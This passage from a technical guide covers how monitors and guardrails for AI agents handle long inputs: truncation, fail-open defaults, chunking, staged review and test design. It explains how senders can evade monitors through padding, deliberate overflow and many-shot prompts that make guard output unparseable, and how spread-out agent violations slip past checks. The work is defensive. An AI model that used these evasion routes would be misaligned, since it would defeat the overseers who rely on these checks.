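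*Paranoid Monitors* got better results from extraction on transcripts adapted from the same collection, possibly because its extractors looked for defined facts rather than deciding what was suspicious. An instruction to list every payment, for example, leaves less room for the agent's explanation to influence the result. No experiment has compared the two kinds of instruction directly.

### What extraction can lose

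The second call can't recover a fact that the first one left out. If the extractor records each relevant fact with probability q, and its omissions are independent, it records all k of them with probability

q^k.

Violations that barely cross a limit are the easiest to miss. If each payment has a 95% chance of reaching the list, all six of the $90 payments reach it only 74% of the time. Omitting one lowers the apparent total to $450, which is within the $500 limit. If the payments had been $120 each, any five would have exceeded the limit, and the list would show the violation about 97% of the time.

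The wording of the notes can matter as much as their completeness. If the extractor tidies up an email address, it may correct the one-letter difference that was the violation. A summary can also drop a condition such as "only if the manager agrees", or the result of an action. Several checks can reveal these losses:

1. Have software count the payments in the log and compare the number with the extractor's list. The same check works for any event that the log marks in a consistent way.
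2. Require exact quotations for names, addresses, amounts and permissions, each with its location. Software can then search the transcript for every quotation and reject notes that contain one it can't find.
3. Write correct notes by hand for a set of known violations, and run the second call on both the handwritten and the extracted notes. If recall is 95% with the handwritten notes and 70% with the extracted ones, the extractor is losing something important. If it is 70% with both, the problem is in the second call or its rules.
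4. Do the same with harmless transcripts that contain unusual but permitted actions. If the extracted notes cause more false alarms than the handwritten ones, the extractor is probably dropping the permissions.

### Checking a transcript as it grows

A monitor can also judge an agent's transcript several times during a session. Martin and Roger tested this by cutting transcripts off after different actions and giving the monitor everything up to each cut. More frequent checks helped it catch malicious actions, because some checks came before much harmless activity had followed the action. To limit the cost, they also tried checking at only a sample of the possible points.

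They warn that violations spread over a whole session could be harder to catch than the short ones they tested. If a sixth payment breaks a spending limit, a check run right afterward will have that payment at the end of its input, but the first payment may be hundreds of thousands of tokens back. Frequent checks do let the monitor stop the agent sooner.

Rereading is expensive. With m evenly spaced checks, each starting from the beginning, the monitor reads (m + 1)/2 times the length of the transcript. For a transcript of 500,000 tokens, leaving out the rules and the monitor's answers:

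| Checks | Transcript tokens read | Equivalent at full price, with caching |
| ---: | ---: | ---: |
| 1 | 500,000 | 500,000 (no caching) |
| 10 | 2,750,000 | 850,000 |
| 100 | 25,250,000 | 3,100,000 |

Caching works well here because each version of the transcript begins with the entire previous version. The last column uses GPT-6 Astra's caching rates and excludes its higher price for prompts above 272,000 tokens.

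Keeping notes between checks would avoid most of the rereading. Each call would receive the rules, the notes so far and only the new part of the transcript. With ten checks, 4,000 tokens of rules and 1,000 tokens of notes, the total would be 550,000 tokens. None of these experiments tested this approach. If a payment were left out of the notes early in the session, it would be missing from every later check.

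### Reviewing several planned actions at once

Some monitors review an agent's planned actions before they take effect, and their operators choose how many actions to include in each call. Longer batches cost less per action and seem better suited to violations that involve several actions. *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (Han, Yan and Zhang, 2026) tested whether longer batches also lead to better verdicts.

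They gave six models batches of one to eight planned actions from two settings, a retail service agent and AppWorld, a test in which agents write programs that use several apps. Each batch came in two versions that differed only in the last action, which was correct in one and wrong in the other. A wrong action might cancel another customer's order or exchange an item for one the customer hadn't asked for. The researchers ran every wrong action on a copy of the database to confirm that the system would have accepted it. In the retail setting, an older open model and a much stronger one gave these results:

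| Planned actions per call | Llama 3.3 70B, recall | False positive rate | Difference, in points | Claude Opus 4.8, recall | False positive rate | Difference, in points |
| ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| 1 | 76.5% | 41.9% | 34.6 | 98.5% | 3.2% | 95.3 |
| 2 | 79.5% | 19.4% | 60.2 | 100% | 19.4% | 80.6 |
| 3 | 89.5% | 54.8% | 34.7 | 100% | 32.3% | 67.7 |
| 5 | 91.5% | 80.6% | 10.8 | 100% | 74.2% | 25.8 |
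| 8 | 97.0% | 93.5% | 3.5 | 100% | 100% | 0.0 |

Llama's recall was highest at eight actions, but by then both models were rejecting nearly everything. The difference between recall and the false positive rate was largest at one or two actions for all six models in both settings. The retail test had only 31 correct batches, so small differences in the false positive rate mean little, but the overall rise is far too large to be due to chance.

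Missing information explains much of this. A batch of eight planned actions doesn't include the results of the first seven, because the agent hasn't carried them out yet. The monitor may see a plan to look up an order and then a plan to refund it, without seeing what the order contained. When Han and colleagues supplied the missing results, Llama's false positive rate at eight actions fell from 93.5% to 29.0%, and the difference rose from 3.5 to 49.0 points. With meaningless padding, the false positive rate was 96.8%. The batches with more actions contained fewer tokens, so the experiment doesn't show that longer text makes monitors reject more. In AppWorld, supplying the results that were available removed only 38% of the rise in false positives, and the cause of the rest is unknown.

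Adjusting the threshold helped only partly. In the retail setting, the models' scores became worse at separating correct batches from wrong ones. In AppWorld, the larger models' scores separated them about as well at eight actions as at two. But for the three open models, new thresholds closed only 5% to 50% of the gap with one-action review.

A monitor can check a small batch of actions and still see the wider context. Even with one planned action per call, the monitor also received the user's goal and the actions already carried out, with their results. A monitor with that information could add up earlier payments each time the agent proposes another. The main experiment put each error in a single action, so it doesn't show how reliably a model would do this. It does suggest that extracted notes should include the results of actions, because without them a monitor may be unable to tell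 that a transcript is harmless.

### Letting a cheap monitor choose what a stronger one reads

Running a strong model over every transcript may cost too much, especially if it must read each one several times. In staged reading, a cheap monitor reads everything, and a stronger one reads what the first selects plus a random sample of the rest. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system for monitoring the company's own agents. The layers are, in order, probes on the model's activations, a reviewer model, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation and a human response. OpenAI evaluates the system with recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic and red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat it.

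If the first monitor selects a share a of the violations, the second recognizes a share b of those it reads, and the operator adds a random share s of the unselected transcripts, overall recall is

b × (a + s × (1 − a)).

Suppose that 100 of 100,000 transcripts contain a violation. The first monitor passes on 90% of these and 5% of the harmless ones, along with a random 1% of the rest. The second monitor then reads about 6,000 transcripts and, if it recognizes 90% of the violations it reads, catches 81. If the second monitor costs 50 times as much per transcript as the first, running both costs about 8% as much as having the second read everything.

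The random sample adds almost nothing to recall because it will usually contain none of the ten violations that the first monitor missed. Its purpose is to estimate how many were missed, but the estimate is poor when violations are rare. Even with a perfect second monitor, finding no violations among 949 sampled transcripts would be consistent with as many as 300 among the 95,000 that the first monitor didn't select. The operator can get better evidence by sampling more heavily just below the selection threshold and by running the first monitor on transcripts with known violations.

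Those known violations should include some that are spread out, because a first monitor that uses little compute may be especially likely to miss them. A probe that scores short passages, or a guard model that reads one chunk at a time, may correctly score each of the six $90 payments as harmless, so the stronger monitor would never receive the transcript. The first stage should therefore also select transcripts by properties of the whole session, such as the number of payments or the monthly total. The second stage needs the whole transcript or complete notes on it, since a selected passage may contain only one of the six payments.

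## Deciding what happens to content the monitor did not read

Even with chunking and staged reading, some inputs will end without a valid verdict on the whole text, and the software still has to pass, block or hold them. There are five common ways for this to happen:

| What happened | What the software receives | How the content can slip through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The input is over the limit | An error or a "skipped" result | The code treats "no violation reported" as "safe" |
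| Silent truncation | A normal verdict on part of the text | The log shows a verdict on the whole text |
| Timeout or outage | No answer in time | The request continues without the check |
| Unparseable output | Text that matches none of the expected labels | The code looks only for the word "unsafe" |
| Refusal to judge | A refusal notice or an apology | The code finds no violation in the refusal |

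The right response depends on why the monitor failed. Retrying can get past a brief outage but won't help with a transcript that is too long. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier approves the coding agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic lists separate auto mode errors for an unavailable model, an action the classifier could not evaluate, a transcript that exceeds its context window, and a request that a safety safeguard refused. Some monitors in *Paranoid Monitors* similarly refused to judge split payments.

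### Silent truncation

Truncation is the hardest of these failures to handle because it produces no error. Suppose the software blocks a document whenever the monitor returns an error or any answer other than "safe". If the monitor reads only part of the document and answers "safe", the software still lets all of it through, so the system is fail-open for the unread part. The log then records the verdict as if it covered the whole text.

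Ronchetti found truncation of this kind in an audit of kNNGuard, the guardrail that compares texts with stored examples. kNNGuard calculates one score from a language model's activations and another from a small text encoder, then uses the more confident score or a blend of the two. The encoder drops everything after the first 256 tokens. In one test, kNNGuard had to judge whether a passage supported the answer to a question, and each input contained the passage first, then the question and the answer. The question began after the cutoff in 61% to 66% of inputs of 257 to 1,000 tokens, depending on the language model, and in all longer ones. For those inputs, the encoder processed neither the question nor the answer it was supposed to check, and nothing in its score indicated this.

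An encoder that could take in the whole input still did little better than chance, and so did the original encoder, even on inputs that fit within 256 tokens. The audit therefore shows how often truncation removed the essential text, but it can't show how many more verdicts would have been correct without truncation.

Truncation even seemed to help on harmful prompts of more than 1,000 tokens. With stored examples of long prompts, the 256-token encoder scored a harmful prompt above a harmless one 89% of the time, compared with 85% for the encoder that processed the full text. Those prompts contained signs of harm throughout, so the first 256 tokens were usually enough. A test set like this would not show the danger of truncating a contract whose only violating paragraph is on page 80.

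The operator can detect truncation by counting the document's tokens before any other software handles the text, then comparing that count with the number of tokens the monitor processed, excluding the specification. Both counts must use the same tokenizer. Many tokenizers have an automatic truncation setting, and turning it off makes an overlong input cause an error. The log should store each verdict with the range of tokens the monitor read, for example "safe, tokens 1 to 3,500 of 42,000". The software can then check that the ranges judged safe cover the whole document before passing it.

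### Answers that the software can't interpret

In the tests by Chen and colleagues, four guard models often gave unparseable answers to inputs of 32,768 words. The study scored each such answer as wrong, which made it a miss on a violating input and a false alarm on a harmless one. A real system would treat all of them the same way, so its results would differ from the published ones. The table estimates those results, assuming that unparseable answers were equally common for violating and harmless inputs:

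| Monitor | Unparseable answers | Recall if they pass | False positive rate if they pass | Recall if they are blocked | False positive rate if they are blocked |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| WildGuard | 39.7% | 0.1% | 3.4% | 39.8% | 43.1% |
| Nemotron Guard V3 | 36.0% | 16.9% | 9.9% | 52.9% | 45.9% |
| Nemotron Guard V2 | 7.5% | 25.1% | 7.6% | 32.5% | 15.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 6.5% | 68.9% | 13.6% | 75.4% | 20.1% |

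Under that assumption, failing closed raises recall and the false positive rate by the same number of points, so it is no better than blocking a random share of the traffic. WildGuard would block harmless inputs slightly more often than violating ones. The operator should therefore try to get a valid verdict before blocking anything. If the monitor runs without randomness, as it did in this study, an identical retry will probably fail the same way. The second attempt should change something, for instance by splitting the text or restricting the output to the permitted labels.

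The content itself can also cause the failure. Chen and colleagues tested YuFeng-XGuard on an attack that puts many example conversations before a harmful request. In 88.1% of cases, the model's answer was unparseable, apparently because it followed the pattern of the examples instead of its required format. Every input in that test was an attack, so blocking the inputs that produced unparseable answers would have raised recall from 10.6% to almost 99%. If an operator lets such inputs through, anyone who can trigger the failure can get around the monitor.

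### The options

An operator has six main ways to handle an input without a complete verdict:

| Option | Effect on a harmless input | Effect on a violation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Block | The sender can't use it | Stopped |
| Pass | None | Gets through, and nobody knows |
| Pass and flag | None at first | Gets through, but a later check may find it |
| Hold for a person | Delay | Stopped if the reviewer finds it |
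| Send to a model with a larger window | A short delay and a small cost | Stopped if that model recognizes it |
| Ask for a shorter input | Extra work for the sender | The sender may remove it, split it or give up |

Passing unread content and flagging it makes sense if the operator can undo the harm, for instance by deleting a post. It is a poor choice for an agent's payment or a leaked password. Flagging is also useless unless someone checks the flagged items.

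Holding an input for human review works only if the reviewer reads it. A reviewer who skims the first ten of 105 pages has covered less than a tenth of the document, so the log should record what the reviewer read. Claude Code returns approvals to the user after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. But Anthropic also reports that auto mode did at least as well as manual review on every measure it tested, including in a study with 1,053 paid testers, so a human decision is not automatically safer.

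Asking for a shorter input suits chat forms, where the sender is present and can respond. The *Input Length Limit Guardrail* in the AI tools for Drupal, a website publishing system, blocks messages over 5,000 characters by default and shows the sender the message's length and the limit. It counts only the latest message unless the operator selects the whole conversation, so ten messages of 4,000 characters each would all pass. If the monitor checks each message separately, it can also miss a violation spread across several messages.

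### When blocking costs less than passing

The choice between blocking and passing depends on three quantities. Let p be the probability that the input contains a violation, given everything the operator knows about it. Let F be the cost of a wrongful block and H the cost of a miss. Blocking has a cost only if the input is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p)F. Passing has a cost only if the input contains a violation, so its expected cost is pH. Blocking is cheaper when pH is greater than (1 − p)F, which simplifies to

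p > F / (F + H).

If a miss is 200 times as bad as a wrongful block, F is 1, H is 200 and the threshold is 1/201, or about 0.5%. The operator should then block an input with a 1% chance of containing a violation, even though 99 out of 100 such blocks will be wrong. If a miss is only 20 times as bad, the threshold rises to 4.8%.

A "safe" verdict on part of the text lowers p, but often by very little. Suppose 1% of long documents contain one short violation, equally likely to be anywhere, and the monitor recognizes 90% of the violations it reads and rarely raises false alarms. If it reads 8.3% of a document and finds nothing, p falls from 1% to 0.93%. The monitor would have to read about 56% of the document without finding anything for p to fall below the 0.5% threshold. A "safe" verdict on the whole document would lower p to about 0.1%.

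Getting a complete verdict is often much cheaper than either blocking or passing. Suppose a wrongful block costs $1, a miss costs $200 and p is 0.5%, so blocking and passing each cost about $1 on average. Sending the 42,000-token document to Claude Haiku 5.5 with 6,500 tokens of rules would cost about half a cent for the input, at the lowest price listed earlier. If the model recognized 90% of violations and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless documents, the total expected cost would be about 11 cents, mostly from missed violations. Even if it recognized only half of the violations, getting the verdict would cost about half as much as blocking or passing.

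The same comparison shows when to involve a person. Paying a reviewer $50 per document makes no sense if a wrongful block costs $1, but may be well worth it if blocking would delay a $100,000 contract.

### When senders choose the length

Using the ordinary violation rate for p would be a mistake if the sender controls the input's length and can learn what happens to overlong inputs.

Suppose that 100 of 100,000 inputs contain a violation and that 2% of all inputs are too long for the monitor. If violations are unrelated to length, about two of the 2,000 overlong inputs contain one. That is 0.1%, below the 0.5% threshold, so passing them would be better than blocking them. But once people learn that overlong inputs go through unread, those whose inputs contain violations have a reason to make them overlong. If just eight of the other 98 violators do so, the overlong inputs contain about ten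 violations, enough to make blocking better. If 50 do, about 2.5% of overlong inputs contain a violation, five times the threshold.

The relevant p is therefore the violation rate among inputs that fail in a particular way, under the policy the operator plans to use. Past records can understate this rate. If overlong inputs have been passing unread, the log contains no violations among them, even if some occurred. If the system has been blocking them, people with harmful content may have stopped sending long inputs, and the violation rate would rise again if the operator let such inputs through.

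The operator can get a better estimate by having a person or a model with a larger window read a random sample of the overlong inputs in full. Even a reviewer who misses nothing must read about 600 inputs without finding a violation before the operator can be 95% confident that the violation rate is below 0.5%. The operator should repeat the check from time to time because senders can change their behavior.

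Someone other than the user may control an input's length. An outsider may have written a web page that an agent reads, and an agent can lengthen its own transcript by running more commands. The ordinary rate is reasonable when nobody with a motive controls the length, as with a company's nightly export of its own records. An operator might therefore pass overlong exports with a flag and block overlong uploads from strangers. Deliberate padding is also worth testing separately, because it can weaken a monitor's verdict even on inputs that fit in the window.

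### The case for each default

Fail-open is easiest to defend during an outage. If the monitor goes down for an hour and 10,000 requests arrive, 0.1% of them with violations, then with F at 1 and H at 200 the expected loss is 9,990 units from blocking them all and about 2,000 from passing them all. This calculation can use the ordinary violation rate as long as senders neither caused the outage nor knew about it. The operator can save the requests and have the monitor judge them later, which at least reveals what got through.

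A fault in a fail-closed safety system can stop a whole product. In *Your request contains invalid content filter policy* (Khazraie Zamanpour, 2026), a customer of Microsoft's Azure cloud service reported that calls to every model had begun to fail with an error about the content filter's policy. The report shows why companies hesitate to make every request depend on a filter, though a single case can't establish how common such failures are.

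A sender can cause a timeout by adding a lot of text, which makes it different from an outage, although the software may record the same error for both. Passing the content after a timeout like this gives senders the same incentive to pad their inputs as passing anything over the length limit. The operator can tell such a timeout from an outage by checking whether short requests from other users are also failing.

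Failing closed is easier to defend for agents that can delete files or spend money, because the harm may be permanent, while a paused agent can often wait a few minutes. finisky's *Inside Claude Code's YOLO Classifier* reports that Claude Code's classifier blocks an action after a malformed response, an error or a timeout. finisky approves of this choice but notes that an unstable classifier will often send users back to approving actions by hand.

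Wrongful blocks can also have serious consequences. In *Azure OpenAI* (Müller, 2025), a customer complained that the safety filter was blocking transcripts of clinical psychology and psychiatry sessions that licensed clinicians had to document. The filter was reacting to the transcripts' subject, not their length, but a length limit could block the same kind of document. Long inputs are often contracts, case files or medical records, and wrongly blocking one of these may do far more harm than wrongly blocking a chat message. If F is 20 and H is still 200, the threshold rises from 0.5% to 9.1%. Blocking all long documents by default could therefore be a poor choice for a hospital and a sensible one for a public chatbot.

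### What current products do

According to their documentation, some guardrail products let unchecked content through by default and others block it. Microsoft's filter for OpenAI models on Azure is fail-open, so if the filter is down or can't finish in time, the request completes without filtering, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. The response has the ordinary success code, 200, and only an error in the filter results shows that the check didn't run. Microsoft advises developers to look for that error.

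Model Armor, which screens prompts and responses, can also fail open when it protects Gemini models. Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* states that requests continue unscreened if Model Armor is unreachable, has an internal error or isn't available in the region. They continue even if the customer has chosen to block violations, although that mode still reports configuration errors such as missing permissions. The integration doesn't screen uploaded documents such as PDFs, so customers have to send those to Model Armor separately. Promptfoo's *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor* warns that a response with no sign of a block doesn't prove that screening took place, and recommends counting skipped checks separately from clean ones.

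Model Armor's handling of overlong text has improved. An earlier version of Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* warned that detection became less accurate above the token limit and that the service returned no error. In July 2025, according to the *Model Armor release notes*, filters began to report when they had skipped detection. Google Cloud says filters now return MATCH_FOUND if they detect a problem, NO_MATCH_FOUND if they find none in a text within the limit, and EXECUTION_SKIPPED if they find none in a text above it.

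Three of the filters, including the one for attempts to override a model's instructions, have a limit of 10,000 tokens, and the sensitive-data filter has a limit of 130,000. If none of them found a match, the 42,000-token document would get three skipped results and one clean result. Software that blocks only on MATCH_FOUND would let the document through, so the developer has to handle skipped results explicitly.

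Other products block unread content by default. LiteLLM, which routes requests to AI models, can use Model Armor to scan attachments. It blocks attachments above Model Armor's 4 MB limit unless the operator changes a setting called fail_on_error, in which case they pass unscanned. The same setting covers Model Armor errors and files that LiteLLM has only as a web link, so an operator who changes it to keep requests going through during an outage also lets oversized files through.

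Aleph Alpha's *Guardrails* describes a system in which each application has its own failure setting. The default setting, "closed", blocks the content when a check fails, while "open" allows it and logs the failure. The system treats any malformed verdict from its language-model judge as a failure. When the judge finds a violation, the operator can choose to block the request, pass it with a label or allow it. The judge's input is capped at 8,000 characters, roughly 2,000 tokens of English, so an operator should find out whether the software rejects longer text or truncates it.

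Aleph Alpha's system has two other features that can let content pass without a full check, even when the failure setting is "closed". If someone turns the guardrails off entirely, the service returns "safe" for every check. If an application shows users the model's answer as it is being written, some of the text can reach them before the verdict. The system rejects such requests unless the operator has explicitly accepted that risk.

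### The same choice in web firewalls

Web firewalls, which inspect requests before they reach a website, have a similar limit. Amazon's AWS WAF inspects only the first 8 KB of a request's body for some services and the first 16 KB for others, a limit customers can raise to 64 KB. If it allows the request, the website receives all of it, including the part the firewall didn't inspect.

AWS gives customers three settings for oversized requests. "Continue" inspects the part within the limit and ignores the rest. "Match" treats the request as meeting the rule's condition, and "No match" treats it as not meeting the condition. In one AWS example, a rule checks a 9,000-byte body for malicious code, but the inspection limit is 8,192 bytes. Under "Continue", the last 808 bytes go uninspected, just as they would with silent truncation.

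Whether the other two settings, "Match" and "No match", are safe depends on the rule's action. "Match" blocks an oversized request if the action is to block, but it can let the request through if the action is to allow. A firewall that blocks everything except approved requests therefore needs "No match" on its approval rules. AWS requires customers to choose a setting in its web console, but the default everywhere else is "Continue". A monitor's operator can avoid applying a default unknowingly by requiring every configuration to state what happens to overlong inputs.

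AWS recommends blocking oversized requests by default and writing narrow rules for those that a site needs to accept. Since rules from other suppliers may handle size differently, it suggests putting a separate size check before them. An operator who buys a guard model can likewise put a token-count check before it, which blocks overlong inputs from unknown senders and sends those from approved sources to a monitor with a larger context window. Using a larger monitor improves on the exceptions in AWS WAF, because that firewall can't inspect all of an oversized request even when a customer has good reason to allow it.

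## Testing the monitor with overlong and padded inputs

Most padding is accidental. Email threads repeat every earlier message and contracts contain pages of standard clauses, so length alone is poor evidence of bad intent. But *Prompt Overflow* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) showed that a sender can evade a monitor that reads less of an input than the model it protects. Operators should therefore test padded inputs on the complete system, including the software that cuts, routes and blocks text.

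### What padding affects in each design

| How the monitor reads | What padding can do | Defence | Cost to people with long documents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up to a fixed limit | Leave part of the text unread | One length cap for the monitor and the protected model | They must shorten the document or wait for another check |
| Everything in one call | Dilute a violation | A cap on the content of each call, set at the effective length | More calls and more chances of a false alarm |
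| In chunks | Separate the parts of a violation | Overlap between chunks, plus a reading of the whole | A longer wait and one more chance of a false alarm |

Many systems need all three defences, because a shared cap does not prevent dilution in inputs below the cap, and chunking to prevent dilution can separate related facts.

### Giving both models the same text

The shared cap follows from the rule that the protected model should receive only text the monitor has read. Web firewalls such as AWS WAF break this rule when they inspect only the start of an oversized request but forward all of it.

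It is safest for one program to prepare the text and send the identical result to both the monitor and the protected model. If the text is prepared separately for each, the inputs can differ in ways that can't be detected from the models' length limits. The monitor might receive only the latest message while the protected model receives the whole conversation, or two programs might extract different text from the same PDF. If the software removes repeated passages for the monitor, the protected model has to receive the shortened version too. The operator can log a fingerprint of each text, a short code computed from its exact characters, and check that the two match.

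The cap doesn't have to equal the length of a single call. If the operator is willing to pay for at most K calls, each with c tokens of content and an overlap of o, the longest input that the monitor can cover is

K × (c − o) + o.

Ten calls of 8,000 tokens with an overlap of 500 give a cap of 75,500 tokens, or about 189 pages. The 105-page document from the earlier examples would fit. A monitor with a 512-token window and a budget of one call would limit inputs to little more than a page, which is too short for most products.

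A user whose document exceeds the cap must shorten it, split it or wait for a slower check. Truncating the text for both models would also satisfy the rule, but a lawyer who asks about a clause on page 200 could then get an answer based on only the first 189 pages. The software should reject the document with an explanation, or at least tell the lawyer where the text was cut.

### What the other two defences cost

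Capping each call at the effective length costs little. In the earlier example with 6,500 tokens of rules and an effective length of 8,000, six calls with a 500-token overlap use 83,500 input tokens. Reading the whole document once more brings the total to 132,000 tokens, or about 1.3 cents at ten cents per million.

The larger drawback of adding the whole reading is that it uses part of the false-alarm allowance. If the operator wants to flag no more than 1% of harmless documents and divides that allowance equally, the whole reading gets 0.5% and the six chunk calls share the other 0.5%. Assuming independent errors, each chunk call can then wrongly flag only about 0.08% of harmless chunks, half the rate allowed without the whole reading.

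Reading the whole document in one call can catch violations whose parts lie far apart. This reading is also open to dilution, so it can't replace the chunk calls, and its recall needs a separate test on such violations. If the document is too long for one call, this reading can use extracted facts instead of the full text.

### Testing every limit

Published guard-model scores are little help in judging how a monitor handles overlong or padded inputs. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, produced in partnership with NVIDIA, compares models on 7,232 prompts from three public test sets but doesn't break the results down by length. Prompts in those sets average 8, 28 and 75 words, according to Chen and colleagues' counts.

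The operator can start by listing every limit between the sender and the protected model. Some limits count bytes or headers instead of tokens. AWS WAF, for example, inspects request headers only up to 8,192 bytes or 200 headers, whichever comes first, so it doesn't inspect five of the headers in a request with 205 short ones. Limits can also depend on the mode of use. Google Cloud's Model Armor has no token limit when it screens streamed text in real time, but its usual limits apply when it buffers the stream first, so a test in one mode doesn't show what happens in the other.

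For each limit, the tester prepares inputs just below it, exactly at it and just above it. Each length needs a harmless version, one with a violation near the beginning and one with a violation near the end. The tester writes down the expected result for each input before running anything. Above Model Armor's 10,000-token limit, for instance, a filter should report either a match or a skipped check, and an ordinary "no match" counts as a failure. After the filter reports, the surrounding software should apply its chosen policy for unread text.

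The tests should also cover rate limits. Model Armor allows 1,200 queries a minute per project by default. If the operator cuts each 42,000-token document into five pieces to stay within the token limit, the system can check 240 such documents a minute. A burst of long documents could exceed that rate, and the test should show whether the extra documents wait, fail or pass unchecked.

### Violations and their harmless twins

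The main test needs known violations, each paired with a harmless item that is as similar as possible. For example, the agent makes the same payment to Jake in two transcripts, but the user authorized it in only one. If the violating items are all about payments and the harmless ones are all about holidays, a monitor can score well by recognizing the topic.

Even carefully built pairs can contain accidental clues. In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu describes an early version of a test in which an AI service told a customer either that customer's own information or someone else's. The wrong value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs, so a monitor could beat chance by distrusting large values. Two advanced models had checked and approved all 40 scenarios. Correcting the bias overturned three of the study's findings. In one, monitors that knew the right value had appeared to reach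 90% accuracy but scored only 68.2% on the corrected test.

Xu concludes that testers should check for such bias with software instead of asking models whether a test looks sound. An operator can try to separate violations from harmless items using simple features, such as length, the largest number or a few keywords. If any of these works much better than chance, the pairs need revision, unless the rule is about that feature.

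The filler needs a similar check. Xu's software found two filler passages that happened to contain values used in the test. Running the monitor on filler alone at each length would also help estimate how many of its apparent detections are accidental.

### The grid

The grid uses the same increasing lengths and five positions as the effective-length test. The shortest inputs should contain almost no filler, to give a baseline, and the longest should be at the cap.

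The tester should use more than one kind of filler. Reasonable choices are ordinary traffic, harmless text on the same subject as the violation, harmless text that looks alarming, and text in another language that users write in. When Chen and colleagues padded inputs with Chinese Wikipedia text, average recall across six monitors fell from 72% at 256 words to 39% at 32,768. The tester should also draw new filler for each input, so that one odd passage can't affect a whole set of results. Ghorbanpour and Fraser repeated each setting 128 times, with a new random selection of sentences each time.

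The test again has to use the real specification, at full length and in its final order. If the company expects the specification to grow, a second run with the longest planned version shows how much room remains.

Eight lengths, five positions and four kinds of filler make 160 combinations, each tested with 240 violations and 240 harmless twins. Lengths double from 1,000 to 128,000 tokens, so the inputs total about 2.4 billion tokens. Sending the 6,500-token specification with every input adds another 500 million. At ten cents per million tokens, the test costs just under $300, before output charges. If the monitor is slow or expensive, a smaller grid may be justified, but it should still include the cap and the hardest position.

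### How many violations one cell needs

Suppose that the target is 90% recall and that the operator believes the monitor really achieves 95%. The usual standard error of a measured recall r on n violations is

√(r(1 − r)/n).

To have about an 80% chance of showing that recall is above the target, the number of violations has to be roughly

n = [(1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.84 × √(0.95 × 0.05)) / (0.95 − 0.90)]² ≈ 240.

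The 1.96 corresponds to a 95% confidence interval and the 0.84 to the 80% chance of success. With 240 violations, the monitor can miss at most 14. A monitor with a true recall of 90% will miss that few only about 2% of the time. A smaller margin requires a much larger sample. Testing a monitor with a true recall of 93% would require about 720 violations for the same chance of success.

The limit of 14 misses comes from the Wilson interval, which works better than the standard interval for proportions in small samples. The standard interval adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors from the observed proportion. If a monitor catches 50 out of 50 violations, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, while the Wilson interval runs from 93% to 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests and found that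 standard intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. Bootstrapping, which resamples the data, is a common alternative, but *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that most bootstrap intervals were also unreliable in small samples, even with about 50 items.

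All these calculations assume that the 240 violations are different. Sixty violations with four kinds of filler also make 240 inputs, but a monitor that misses a veiled threat in one filler will probably miss it in the others. If each violation appears m times, the variance of the result grows by a factor of about

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where ρ (rho) measures how similar the results for the same violation are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this effect on math questions generated from templates. With 100 questions from 100 templates, the score typically varied by 2.7 points between random draws. With ten versions of each of ten templates, it varied by 9.2 points. The value of ρ was about 0.74.

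If ρ were as high as 0.74 for a monitor, the 240 inputs made from 60 violations would give only as much information as about 75 independent inputs. But ρ could be much lower. It was typically about 0.04 for coding tasks from the same software project in Qiu's data, so the operator should estimate it from a small pilot test. Reusing the same violations in different cells is still a good idea because it makes the cells easier to compare. But if the operator pools five positions, the resulting 1,200 inputs would be equivalent to only about 300 independent ones at a ρ of 0.74.

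Harmless inputs need a separate calculation. Testing 300 harmless inputs can confirm a false positive rate below 1% only if none causes a false alarm. With one false alarm, the operator needs about 470 inputs, and with two, about 630. Position matters less for harmless inputs, so the operator can pool the cells at each length, again allowing for repeated items.

### Why an average over models is misleading

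Testers have to run the grid on the actual monitor because models respond so differently to length. Even complete input coverage can't help when the evidence isn't in the input, as in Xu's test of leaks between customers. The clean and leaking transcripts followed the same statistical pattern, so no monitor could distinguish them from a single transcript. Accuracy with one transcript stayed between 49.6% and 50.3%, where chance is 50%, as transcript length rose from 2 turns to 64.

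Monitors did much better when they also had a second run of the same request, with only the other customer's data changed, and a rule for comparing the two runs. Average accuracy was 90.0% on single exchanges and 86.3% on sessions of 16 turns. Between 2 and 64 turns, two of the seven models, Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen2.5 72B, got worse by up to 39 points. The other five held steady or improved by up to 9 points.

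Two of the seven models lost 39 points and the other five lost nothing, so the average loss of 11 points doesn't describe any of them. The two that declined had been nearly perfect on short sessions and ended barely above chance, and nothing in their short-session results predicted the decline. These figures apply only to monitors that compare two runs, and all seven models are now old. They still show why an operator can't estimate a monitor's losses from an average over other models or from that monitor's score on short inputs.

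### What to report

The main result is a table that lists recall and false positive rates at each input length, with results for the worst position and the worst filler beside the average. Combined scores such as F1 can hide which kind of error is growing. For this reason, Artificial Analysis publishes recall alongside the share of safe content allowed.

The results table should give the share of invalid outputs at each length in its own column. Xu counted a test condition as failed if fewer than half the answers were readable, and reran the one that failed. That is sensible when studying how models judge, but an operator should keep such failures in the results because real users will encounter them.

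For live traffic, the operator should report both the share of inputs the monitor read in full and the share of the total text it read. Suppose the monitor reads all of 98,000 inputs that are 1,000 tokens long, but only 3,500 tokens of each of 2,000 inputs that are 42,000 tokens long. It has then read 98% of the inputs in full but only 58% of the text. Reporting coverage separately for each range of input lengths makes this gap easy to find. An input counts as unread if its check was skipped or timed out.

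The report should also give the share of long documents that the system blocked, delayed or returned to the sender. Otherwise a team could improve every other figure by lowering the cap, which would make the system worse for everyone with a long document.

### Acceptance criteria

The operator should set the criteria before seeing the results. For a target of 90% recall and 1% false positives, they could be:

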